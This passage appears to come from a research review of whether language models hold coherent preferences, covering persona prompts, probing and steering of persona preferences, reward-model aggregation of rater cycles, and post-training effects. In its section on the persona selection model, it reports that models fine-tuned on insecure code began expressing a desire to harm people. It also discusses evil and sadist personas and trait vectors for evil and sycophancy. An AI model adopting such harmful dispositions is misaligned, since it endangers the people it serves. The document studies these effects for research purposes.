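Goldstein traces incoherence to the way language models choose words. An agent estimates how good each action would be and picks the best, while a language model picks the words most likely to follow the prompt. Goldstein argues that these procedures are so different that a next-word predictor's preferences must be exploitable.

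Models do choose by probability, but this doesn't imply that their preferences are incoherent. A model can give its highest probability to the option with the highest value. If the software then takes the most likely answer, the model behaves exactly like an agent that maximises value. Reasoning models come close to this with simple gambles.

Goldstein also assumes that a model's probabilities fit together across questions, as they would if they all came from one fixed-weight mixture. Current models often fail this condition. In the study of moral principles, 47 of the 60 sets of choices failed it. A model that fails it could even give more consistent answers, by adjusting some probabilities to fit others. Goldstein replies that this adjustment would make the model worse at predicting text. That is a good reason to expect the adjustment to be rare after pre-training, but post-training can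 reward a model for things other than predicting text.

Another premise is that the model remains uncertain between rankings, because training punishes extreme predictions. Liu, Geng and colleagues found the opposite for models that reasoned step by step, which gave the same answer every time to each of 1,000 randomly sampled gambling problems at a temperature of 0.7. However, a model can calculate an answer to a gamble, and political or moral choices may leave more uncertainty.

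A model can be very uncertain without having cyclic preferences. Goldstein's example gives 40% of the weight to the ranking ABC and 20% each to BCA, CAB and CBA, so there is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40. In the second column of the table below, ABC also has 40% of the weight and the rest is spread over all the other rankings, but there is no cycle.

| | Goldstein's weights | Weights without a cycle |
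|---|---|---|
| ABC | 40% | 40% |
| ACB | 0% | 20% |
| BAC | 0% | 20% |
| BCA | 20% | 5% |
| CAB | 20% | 10% |
| CBA | 20% | 5% |
| A over B | 60% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 65% |
| A over C | 40% | 80% |

The argument also requires separate conversations, as Goldstein accepts, so it shows how a next-word predictor can have circular preferences, but not that it must have them.

Goldstein makes a parallel argument about probabilities. Suppose events A and B can't both happen, and a model is unsure which of three forecasts to trust.

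| Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model's most likely answers are 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". If it trades $100 bets at those odds, it pays a total of $70 for separate bets on A and B and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. Goldstein points out that a person could avoid this by averaging the forecasts, which gives 21%, 25% and 46%. A researcher could do the same with the model's answers.

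*OptimismBench* (2026) shows that real models follow some rules of probability much better than others. In 50 English test items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. But all five models in the comparison failed 28% to 33% of the time to keep their estimates moving in the right direction as a relevant quantity in the question increased. Goldstein is right to expect some incoherence, but these failures could also be ordinary errors in judging how much the quantity matters.

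Goldstein suggests that people could exploit circular preferences to drain a dangerous AI system's resources by repeatedly offering it trades. The evidence so far makes this unpromising, because current models' cycles should occur mainly among options they value about equally. A model would have little reason to pay much to swap one such option for another.

Goldstein also contrasts language models with people, whose mistakes he attributes to noise or particular biases that distort an underlying set of preferences. May's students don't fit this description well, because a vote among criteria needn't reflect any single ranking. Models and people differ more clearly in details, such as selling prices below buying prices. The table lists the main causes of incoherence and how to tell them apart.

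| Cause | Pattern it predicts | Test that helps to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight mixture of consistent authors | Cycles whose weakest link is at most 2/3 at temperature 1, and equal shares in both common-ratio problems | Apply the mixture test with order and wording fixed, then ask all three questions in one conversation, where cycles should disappear |
| Context switching | Cycles of any strength, with each answer typical of the people who write about that pair | Name every option in each prompt and state who is writing |
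| Copied human biases | The same reversals as people, on the same problems | Give people and models new problems, and compare their shares at temperature 1 |
| A vote among several criteria | The same cycle each time, even within one conversation | Tell the model to use only one criterion |
| Option order | Answers that follow position or label | Swap positions and labels |
| Wording | Shifts in probability when the facts stay the same | Reword the question and read the probabilities directly |
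| Random error around one ranking | Occasional cycles but none in the majority choices, and weaker majorities when all chances shrink | Repeat each question many times, then scale down the chances |
| Sharpening of a mixture | Failures of the mixture test with the majority choices unchanged | Compare temperature 1 with lower temperatures, and the model before and after post-training |

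## Prompting the model to take on a persona

Users often tell a model who to be, such as a strict editor or a retired nurse. In the mixture formula, this description gives more weight to authors who fit it. A more specific description should therefore leave fewer authors to disagree with one another, so the model's choices should contain fewer cycles.

### What a more specific description should do

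With equal weights, Condorcet's three authors produce a cycle a third of the time when the model answers each question in a new conversation at temperature 1. If a description makes the economist (ABC) four times as likely as each of the others, the weights become 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, the majority choices follow the economist's ranking, and the chance of a cycle falls to a quarter. If the description gives the economist 90% of the weight and the others 5% each, the chance is about 9%.

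On average, adding detail to a description can't increase writers' disagreement about a pair of options. If half of all writers favor the tax, two writers drawn at random disagree half the time. If a description divides them into two equal groups, one 80% in favor and the other 20%, two writers from the same group disagree only 32% of the time.

Adding detail to a persona has a less predictable effect on cycles. Suppose half of all writers rank the policies ABC, and the other half divide equally among ABC, BCA and CAB. The whole population has no majority cycle, because two thirds of writers rank the policies ABC. But a prompt that describes only the second half produces Condorcet's full cycle. A single extra detail can therefore create a cycle, although cycles should be rare once a description fits only a few like-minded people.

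### Why the prediction may fail

A description such as "a retired nurse" fits many people, and their views on carbon taxes differ. Kang and colleagues point out that a few traits never specify an individual. If two conversations start from the same traits, the model may invent further details that conflict, because it has in effect picked a different person who fits each time. They don't regard this as an error. They recommend adding any invented details to later prompts, or starting with a long life story or samples of one person's conversation.

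The model may also draw on what other people write about retired nurses rather than what retired nurses write themselves. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) tested four models in studies with 3,200 participants from 16 demographic groups and found that the models misrepresented the groups and understated the variety within them.

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) more directly compares models told to be native speakers of a language with models writing in that language. In a forced choice between kinds of advice, the models given the persona favored confrontation more and redirection less. Three wordings of the persona gave the same result. One possible explanation is that text in a language comes mostly from its speakers, whereas a description of those speakers may make the model draw on what outsiders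 write about them. However, the language of a conversation can change a model's behavior in other ways, so the difference may not come from outsiders' views.

Post-training adds a complication, because a chatbot treats a description as an instruction to act out. Kang and colleagues found this in travel-planning conversations where the simulated user had a private list of wishes. When the other side opened by asking how they were, a human user replied that they were fine, while an instruction-tuned model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. Such models expressed three to seven times as many of their assigned preferences per message as people did. (Part of the gap arose because the models repeated the wording of the list, which made their preferences easier to detect.)

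A character who mentions its preferences at every opportunity may be very consistent, so if a persona prompt reduces preference cycles, it may do so because the model has replaced a varied group with a caricature.

A prompt may also fail to outweigh what a model learned in training. *More Than Just Style* (2026) trained models to have particular personalities, then prompted them to adopt the opposite ones. The prompts changed the models' choices, and sometimes reversed them, but did not consistently override the trained preferences.

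### One direction for many personas

If a model can take on many personas, it might store each one's preferences separately or use the same internal machinery for all of them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They showed each model two tasks at a time and had it choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They calculated a score for each task from these choices, as Mazeika and colleagues did for outcomes.

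They then trained a probe, a formula that predicts a task's score from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. The weights define a direction in that activity, and the further the activity lies along it, the higher the predicted score. On tasks not used to train it, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

This first probe learned only from the default assistant, with no persona prompt. To see whether it worked for other characters, Gilg and colleagues measured the preferences of 15 prompted personas in Gemma and chose a varied set of six:

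- Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences
- a mathematician who dislikes tasks without a definite answer
- a strategist who wants influence and control
- a contrarian who avoids the obvious choice
- a slacker who prefers whatever takes least effort
- an evil character named Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty

The prompts had large effects. The evil persona's scores correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that only tracked the assistant's preferences would have done worse than guessing. But the assistant's probe, when applied to the network's activity under the evil persona, correlated with that persona's scores at +0.24. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the other personas and tested each persona's probe on the other personas' choices. In all 42 combinations, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would predict.

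The probe does transfer between personas, but only modestly. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's scores, and the average correlation across the 42 combinations, about 0.44, accounts for 19%. The probe's predictions also resembled the preferences of the persona it was trained on more than those of the persona it was applied to.

Changing the activity had a much larger effect. When the researchers pushed Gemma's activity along the assistant's direction for one task and against it for the other, the six personas chose the favored task about 95% of the time. Reversing the push lowered this to about 5%. They could also make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, so the direction does more than strengthen obedience to the persona prompt.

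The same method did not control choices in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues also trained a sadist persona into the weights of a version of Qwen, rather than only prompting for it. Probes barely transferred between the default assistant and the sadist (correlations of −0.10 and +0.05). Probes did transfer to characters that other researchers had trained into the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may fit several personas' preferences into a shared space that larger models don't need.

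### Does shared machinery count against separate authors?

The mixture formula describes a model's answers but doesn't specify how the network computes them. A network could use one mechanism to evaluate options for every persona, with the persona determining what counts as good, just as a payroll program uses the same code to calculate different pay for different employees. The answers could then follow the formula exactly even if the network contained no separate copy of any author.

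Some researchers think of personas as masks worn by a single agent with one fixed set of preferences, which, if true, would make the picture of separate authors less plausible. Gilg and colleagues looked for signs of this by checking whether the errors of probes trained on other personas leaned towards the assistant's preferences. The errors leaned towards the assistant's preferences about as much as towards Aura's and the strategist's, and slightly less than towards the mathematician's, so the assistant did not appear to be the underlying agent.

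Their experiment can't show whether each persona is consistent, because giving every task a single score hides any cycles in the choices. Gilg and colleagues argue that personas are more likely than models to be capable of having welfare, partly because having welfare seems to require broadly consistent preferences. The specificity prediction would support this view if it held, but we can't assume that it does.

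### Intended and inferred priorities

Evidence that a persona keeps the same priorities in different situations would be a step towards showing that it is consistent. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, wrote 24 personas with known priorities and tested them on Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Some personas cared about one thing only, while others balanced two or three. The researchers described a persona's value for an outcome as

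*m*[(1 − *a*) × own money + *a* × partner's money] − *q* × inequality + *e* × environment

where *m*, *q* and *e* are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. A negative *q* means that the persona likes inequality. The sizes of the three weights add up to 1.

Each persona played three games against a scripted partner and was told the partner's rules in the prompt. In one game, players paid into a common fund; in another, they contributed to avoid a shared loss; and in the third, they took from a resource that could run out. The personas also answered 15 sets of direct questions, such as how to divide money with someone else. Abels and colleagues estimated the personas' priorities from their choices, allowing for errors such as short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating moves.

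The estimates broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the direct questions. The table gives averages for some of the intended values.

| Priority | Intended | Inferred from games | Inferred from direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the concern for money (*a*) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share of the concern for money (*a*) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
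| Equality (*q*) | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Equality (*q*) | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Money (*m*) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment (*e*) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Environment (*e*) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

Extreme instructions worked better than moderate ones. In the games, personas with intended weights on money of 1/3 and 1/2 averaged nearly the same, at 0.47 and 0.48. The figure of 0.76 for the environment is the average of three very different results, 0.88 and 0.99 in two games and only 0.42 in the game with the limited resource. In that game, taking less can also raise a player's own earnings, so the choices may not clearly separate greed from environmental concern.

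The comparison with unprompted models is more relevant to the specificity prediction. Without a persona, all three models valued their own and their partner's earnings about equally when they answered direct questions, but in the games they cared almost only about their own. Context switching would produce this gap if the models imitated more generous people when answering surveys about sharing than when playing games. When the models were given a persona told to be purely selfish or purely generous, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

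However, these personas state the priorities that the tests measure, so a model could succeed by following instructions without narrowing down a set of authors. The personas also left some of the difference between direct questions and games. Without personas, the models put more weight on the environment in direct questions than in games, and they still did when prompted with personas that ignore the environment (0.21 versus 0.03).

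The departures from the instructions were partly systematic. Priorities estimated from one game generally matched those estimated from another about as well as the written instructions did, and letting the estimates depart from the instructions improved predictions of new choices. So a persona seems to have fairly stable priorities that are close, but not identical, to the ones in its description. These results don't show that a persona has a single ranking, though. A persona that always balanced money and the environment could get similar average weights to one that alternated between acting like a miser and acting like an environmentalist, because the analysis would treat the alternation as error.

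### Rich and poor gamblers

Persona prompts can greatly change a model's attitude to risk. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play simulated slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The model could play up to 50 rounds and stop at any point. Each persona played 150 sessions at temperature 1, divided among three machines with different odds.

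| Persona | Starting balance | Average rounds played | Average bet as a share of starting balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| Middle-income | $500 | 7.8 | 4.5% |
| Poor | $50 | 37.4 | 13.5% |

More than half of the poor persona's sessions ran to the limit. The persona's risk rating hardly changed from the first round to the last, even though one of the machines paid out only 35% of the time.

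Dubedy suggests that the model may have learned a real pattern from its training text, described in prospect theory, that people take more risks when they feel they are losing. Or it may be completing a stereotype of how rich and poor people behave. Dubedy concludes that the data can't easily separate the two explanations, and that the distinction may matter little if both predict the same behavior. But it matters for the argument about authors, because on the first explanation the model could be drawing on the choices of people in that position, while on the second it draws on what others say about them.

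The instructions in the prompts may explain the difference more simply. The prompt told the rich persona to "preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk" and the poor one to "take calculated risks to improve your financial situation". Dubedy correctly replies that the prompts didn't specify how long to play or which strategy to report, but they did indicate which persona should take more risk. Swapping the goals while keeping the balances would show how much of the effect comes from wealth. Prospect theory also fits awkwardly, since a poor person who starts with $50 has not yet lost anything. The theory predicts risk-taking only if they compare the $50 with a larger sum.

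*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) adds support for the stereotype reading. It gave two small models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, 400 detailed personas, half of them men and half women. When asked about each person's attitude to risk, Llama called 44% of the men and 4% of the women risk-loving, and OLMo called 66% of the men and 4.5% of the women risk-loving. The difference shrank when the models instead played the person and invested $10. Llama put an average of $6.33 into shares as a man and $5.11 as a woman.

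In the last test, the models chose between gambles and sure amounts, again in character, and the difference almost disappeared. Llama's estimated sensitivity to gains was 1.218 for male personas and 1.219 for female personas, and age made no significant difference either. A persona can therefore strongly affect a model's statements about someone while barely affecting the choices it makes as that person. The models were small, though, and another language model wrote the personas and may have built stereotypes into them.

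An expected-utility maximiser can be cautious or reckless, so different attitudes to risk are not a sign of incoherence. The relevant test is whether a persona's choices satisfy independence. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) comes closer to testing this. Without a persona prompt, GPT-4o took probabilities at face value and behaved almost exactly like an expected-utility maximiser. Prompts that made it more open to experience increased its willingness to take risks for gains (a correlation of 0.63), and several traits changed how heavily it weighed losses. These changes are compatible with independence as long as the persona still takes probabilities at face value, but the reported correlations don't cover distortions of probability.

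### Is a persona more consistent than the unprompted model?

No published study appears to have counted preference cycles or failures of independence as descriptions become more specific. The nearest evidence comes from spending experiments. Someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out circular chains of such preferences, apart from ties. Economists measure violations with an efficiency score. A score of 1 normally means no violations, and a score of 0.95 means roughly that the violations would disappear if each budget were 5% smaller.

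In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), adding demographic details to the prompt left GPT's scores unchanged. But its scores without those details already averaged more than 0.997, as Andrews notes, so there was almost no inconsistency for a persona to remove. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports scores of 0.95 to 1.00 for four unprompted models, compared with averages of 0.86 to 0.98 in human experiments.

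However, Andrews also reports that giving a model an expert role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. This counts against the simple version of the prediction, but the unprompted chatbot may be the wrong baseline. Post-training has already given it a particular character, so telling it to be an economist may replace that narrow character with those of a large and divided profession. The prediction applies most clearly to models that have only been pre-trained, whose default behavior is closer to that of the whole population of authors.

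### An experiment that would test the prediction

A researcher could use an open model in two versions, before and after post-training, and choose ten outcomes that people rank differently. These form 45 pairs and 120 triples. The prompts would have several levels of detail:

- no description
- unrelated text as long as the longest description, since even irrelevant context can shift a model's values
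- a phrase, such as "a retired nurse"
- a paragraph about the person's background
- a life story of several thousand words
- the same life story with the person's ranking of the outcomes added, to check that the model can follow a ranking at all

The descriptions must not mention the outcomes, except at the last level. The life stories should come from several dozen volunteers, who would also face the same choices.

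The researcher would ask each question in a new conversation, with the options in both orders, and read the probabilities at temperature 1. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the probability of a cycle in 20 models and found that models with a strong position bias were more likely to have cyclic preferences. The researcher would also analyze each persona separately, since pooling them would recreate the mixture. The researcher could score transitivity as Tak and colleagues do, but in their test of independence they instruct the model to maximize money, which would override the persona. Gambles like Kahneman and Tversky's, scaled down and with new amounts, would test independence better.

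The main explanations predict different results as the descriptions become more detailed.

| Source of the inconsistency | Choices among outcomes | Gambles before and after all chances shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight mixture of consistent authors | Disagreement shrinks on average, and cycles nearly vanish with life stories | Equal shares at every level of detail |
| Context switching | Cycles shrink, including those too strong for a fixed-weight mixture | Any reversal shrinks |
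| Copied human biases | Disagreement shrinks, but cycles that many individuals share remain | The reversal remains |
| Random error around one ranking | The ranking may change, but the amount of error stays about the same | Majorities weaken but don't reverse, at every level |

Fewer cycles would not be enough to confirm the prediction, because a stereotype can also be consistent. The researcher could ask strangers to read each description and guess what the volunteer chose, then compare the model's answers with both the guesses and the volunteers' own choices. If the answers matched the guesses better, the model would be drawing on how others see such people. A stereotype should also remove most of the disagreement as soon as the prompt mentions a retired nurse, whereas drawing on a population of authors should reduce it gradually as the prompt adds details of the life story.

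## Training the model into a single assistant character

A prompted persona lasts for one conversation. Post-training changes the model itself, and developers use it to give the model the same helpful character in every conversation. If they succeed, disagreements among the writers of its training text may no longer affect its choices, in which case premise 4 would fail.

### The persona selection model

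Marks and colleagues argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Their main evidence is that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Models trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks also began to express a desire to harm people. This makes sense if training makes the model more like the person who would have written the training answers, since someone who hides security holes in code is probably malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared, because a helpful person might also comply with such a request.

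*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for directions in the internal activity of OLMo-3-7B that correspond to traits such as evil and sycophancy. The first usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pre-training, and pushing the fully post-trained model's activity along them still brought out the traits. Post-training therefore seems to reuse characters learned in pre-training. Traits are different from preference rankings, though, since a rude economist and a polite one may agree completely about carbon taxes.

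Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. They consider the possibility that post-training also teaches a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer as Bob when someone mentions those Olympics and as Alice otherwise. The same mechanism applied to values would be context switching, which can produce cyclic preferences even if each character's preferences are consistent.

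Their account also allows for other kinds of incoherence. When Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, they attributed this to the model's failure to portray the Assistant well. That may be right, but then a contradiction isn't strong evidence against the idea of a single character.

### What selection would remove

Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter version of their idea, which they consider somewhat too strong, in which each training reply acts as evidence about who is writing. In terms of the mixture formula,

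new weight of author *i* ∝ old weight × P(training replies | author *i*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Take Condorcet's three authors with equal weights. If each training reply is twice as likely to come from the economist as from either of the others, ten replies multiply the economist's relative weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The economist then has 99.8% of the weight, and the cycle is gone. But if the replies are about recipes and spreadsheets, and all three authors would write them equally well, the weights don't change and the cycle survives.

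Selection therefore removes only the disagreements that the training replies bear on. Gemma 4 31B may be an example, since its choices fitted a single ranking on moral dilemmas but about three different rankings on jokes. Training that directly addresses a preference can set it precisely. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that a model fine-tuned to have a chosen attitude to risk then made choices among investment portfolios that closely matched that attitude.

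Later training doesn't necessarily remove habits a model learned earlier. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that the Tülu 3 models had picked up from example dialogues through two further stages of post-training. The habits sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, in ways the researchers could not predict, but they generally did not disappear.

### Raters as a second crowd

Post-training can also introduce new disagreement, because the people who rate the model's answers may disagree as much as the authors did. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, these raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to assign scores that predict their judgments. The language model then learns to give answers with high scores.

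Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three equally common raters, who each score three answers.

| Rater | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 | CAB |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 5 | BCA |
| Third | 9 | 8 | 7 | ABC |

These are the three rankings in Condorcet's example, so a randomly chosen rater agrees with any given link of the cycle with probability 2/3. Averaging the scores would give a three-way tie, because each answer has a mean score of 5.

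The usual reward model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / [e^r(A) + e^r(B)]

where *r* is an answer's score. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score, because each wins half its comparisons overall. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one each time.

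Liu, Long and colleagues prove that no other way of scoring would solve the problem. They assume that each rater has a strict ranking of the answers and that no comparison ends in a tie. By their definition, a reward model captures the raters' preferences if, for every pair of answers, it gives a higher score to the one that a majority prefers. For three or more answers to the same prompt, such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The definition ignores the size of each majority, so when there is a cycle, even a reward model that only had to get the order right would fail.

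### How a single score hides disagreement

Suppose 34% of raters rank three answers ABC, 33% BCA and 33% CAB. A wins slightly more pairwise comparisons than B or C, so it gets the highest score. A language model trained only to maximize the score will always answer A, although 66% of the raters prefer C to A. The model will seem to have a settled preference, but that preference depends on one percentage point of the raters. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to show that a tiny change in the mix of raters can switch a model from always giving one answer to always giving another.

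One proposal is to train the model to give answers that raters prefer to those of any competing model, without scoring each answer separately. In an example with three answers and nearly equal groups of raters, this method gives each answer about a third of the probability. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, apart from ties, the method settles on one answer if and only if a majority of raters prefers that answer to each of the others. The method represents the raters better, but it does so by keeping many people's preferences in the model rather than those of a single character. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), nobody has yet run standard tests of consistent preferences, such as the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), on models trained with objectives that relax the usual assumptions about scores.

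A reward model gives each answer a single score, which forces a ranking only on answers to the same prompt. Researchers who test for cyclic preferences use a different prompt for each pair of options, and the reward model scores each answer together with its prompt. It can therefore give the higher score to "the tax" when the alternative is subsidies, "the subsidies" when the alternative is a ban, and "the ban" when the alternative is the tax. If these are the majority views, training on the reward model's scores can give the language model the whole cycle.

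It can even make the cycle stronger. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of such training:

new P(answer) ∝ old P(answer) × e^(β × score)

The number β is larger when training does less to keep the model close to its original behavior. With a two-thirds majority, the gap between the two scores is ln 2, so training multiplies the odds by 2^β. If the authors' text had already given the model odds of 2 to 1 and β is 4, the odds become 32 to 1. Each answer in the cycle then has a probability of 97%, far higher than any fixed-weight mixture of consistent people could produce.

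### Writing the character into pre-training

Developers can rely less on raters if they describe one character in writing and train the model on that description. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did this from the start of pre-training. They define a persona by values that stay consistent even if its behavior varies with the situation, and they worry that an ordinary assistant is a patchwork of many speakers.

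Another language model, guided by a written constitution, added a first-person comment to about 10% of the training documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Some had the comments in their training data throughout pre-training, some only near the end, and some not at all. All then had the same post-training, on 300,000 conversations written in the voice of the intended character.

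The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Models that saw the comments throughout training ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while all the others ranked learning and creativity highest. The models that saw the comments throughout also chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than ordinary models and about 19 points less often than models that saw the comments only near the end. In smaller models with less training, these gaps were only about 2 and 4 points.

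Identical post-training produced different values, depending on which characters pre-training had made available. These results don't show whether the values were more coherent, because Minder and colleagues gave each value a single rating, like a chess player's, which would hide any cycles in the models' preferences. They have released the models, so other researchers could count the cycles. If having one well-defined character makes preferences coherent, the models that saw the comments throughout should have the fewest cycles.

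### Fewer rankings or sharper probabilities

Post-training can make a model more decisive by shifting weight towards one ranking or by pushing all the choice probabilities towards 0 or 1. The table starts from Condorcet's three authors with equal weights and shows one example of each. In the last row, the odds of every choice are cubed.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Chance of a cycle in separate conversations | Mixture test |
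|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 33% | Pass |
| 80% of the weight on ABC, 10% on each of the others | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 17% | Pass |
| Equal weights, sharpened | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 70% | Fail |

Measuring only how often each model repeats its answers would show similar improvements in both cases. Counting cycles distinguishes the two cases here, but it doesn't always work. In the earlier mixture with weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, the same sharpening lowers the chance of a cycle from 28% to 22%, so a drop in cycles after post-training doesn't prove that fewer rankings remain.

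Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that post-training exaggerates majorities. They trained three models on survey answers that mixed the majority views of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in chosen proportions. With all five combinations of training methods, the models favored the larger group's answers more strongly than the training data did, at least on questions the data covered. Reasoning before answering largely removed the exaggeration. When only two groups disagree, sharpening and selection both favor the larger group, so distinguishing between them would require at least a third group.

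Dierking and colleagues come closer to separating the two effects. They trained models towards one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism, and then instructed them to answer from the other side. Sharpening alone should leave this ability intact, since the instruction would give the other side more weight. But the ability declined as training continued, mostly because the models could no longer recognize which answer fitted the other side. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the ability and mostly preserved the models' usual answers, so the other perspective had not been entirely lost.

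### The same model before and after

Few studies compare a model's preferences before and after post-training, and most are hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 texts in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the Assistant likes and one it dislikes. The post-trained model tended to predict the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the pre-trained version gave each outcome a probability near 50%. The Assistant's preferences evidently affect the model's predictions outside the Assistant's own replies. But 50% is the right prediction for a fair coin, so the pre-trained model's predictions don't show how the people who wrote its training text would rank the tasks.

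*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares Llama 3.1-70B and Hermes 3.1, which share the same pre-trained weights but had different post-training. Their preferences over 15 outcomes correlated at only 0.05, whereas Llama's correlated at 0.57 to 0.60 with those of three unrelated models. This suggests that post-training largely determines a model's preferences. But the paper doesn't treat this as established, and recommends repeating the comparison with a higher limit on answer length.

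*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found that pre-trained models were generally more consistent than their fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuned Llama 3 was very consistent about women's rights and very inconsistent about euthanasia, while its pre-trained version showed no such contrast. Partial selection could produce this pattern. But the study measured how similar a model's answers were, and they can be similar for reasons unrelated to values, such as a tendency to choose the first option.

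Pre-trained models may also be unable to do the task. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared pre-trained and post-trained models as judges of text and found that the pre-trained ones could not apply the grading criteria at all. The difference between the two kinds of model therefore reflected new abilities as well as any change in preferences.

The most relevant evidence is still the earlier study of Llama models choosing between gambles. Every clear failure in that study came from a model with post-training. Sharpening could explain this, but the selection of a single consistent character could not.

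A better comparison would use log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], measured at temperature 1 before and after post-training. If a bias towards the first option adds a constant to that option's log-odds, averaging the log-odds over both orders of presentation removes it, even when the model nearly always picks the first option. Uniform sharpening then multiplies the log-odds of every pair by the same number, while selection changes some pairs more than others. For example, if the weights on the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB go from 60%, 20% and 20% to 90%, 5% and 5%, the log-odds of A over B roughly double, while those of A over C grow more than fivefold.
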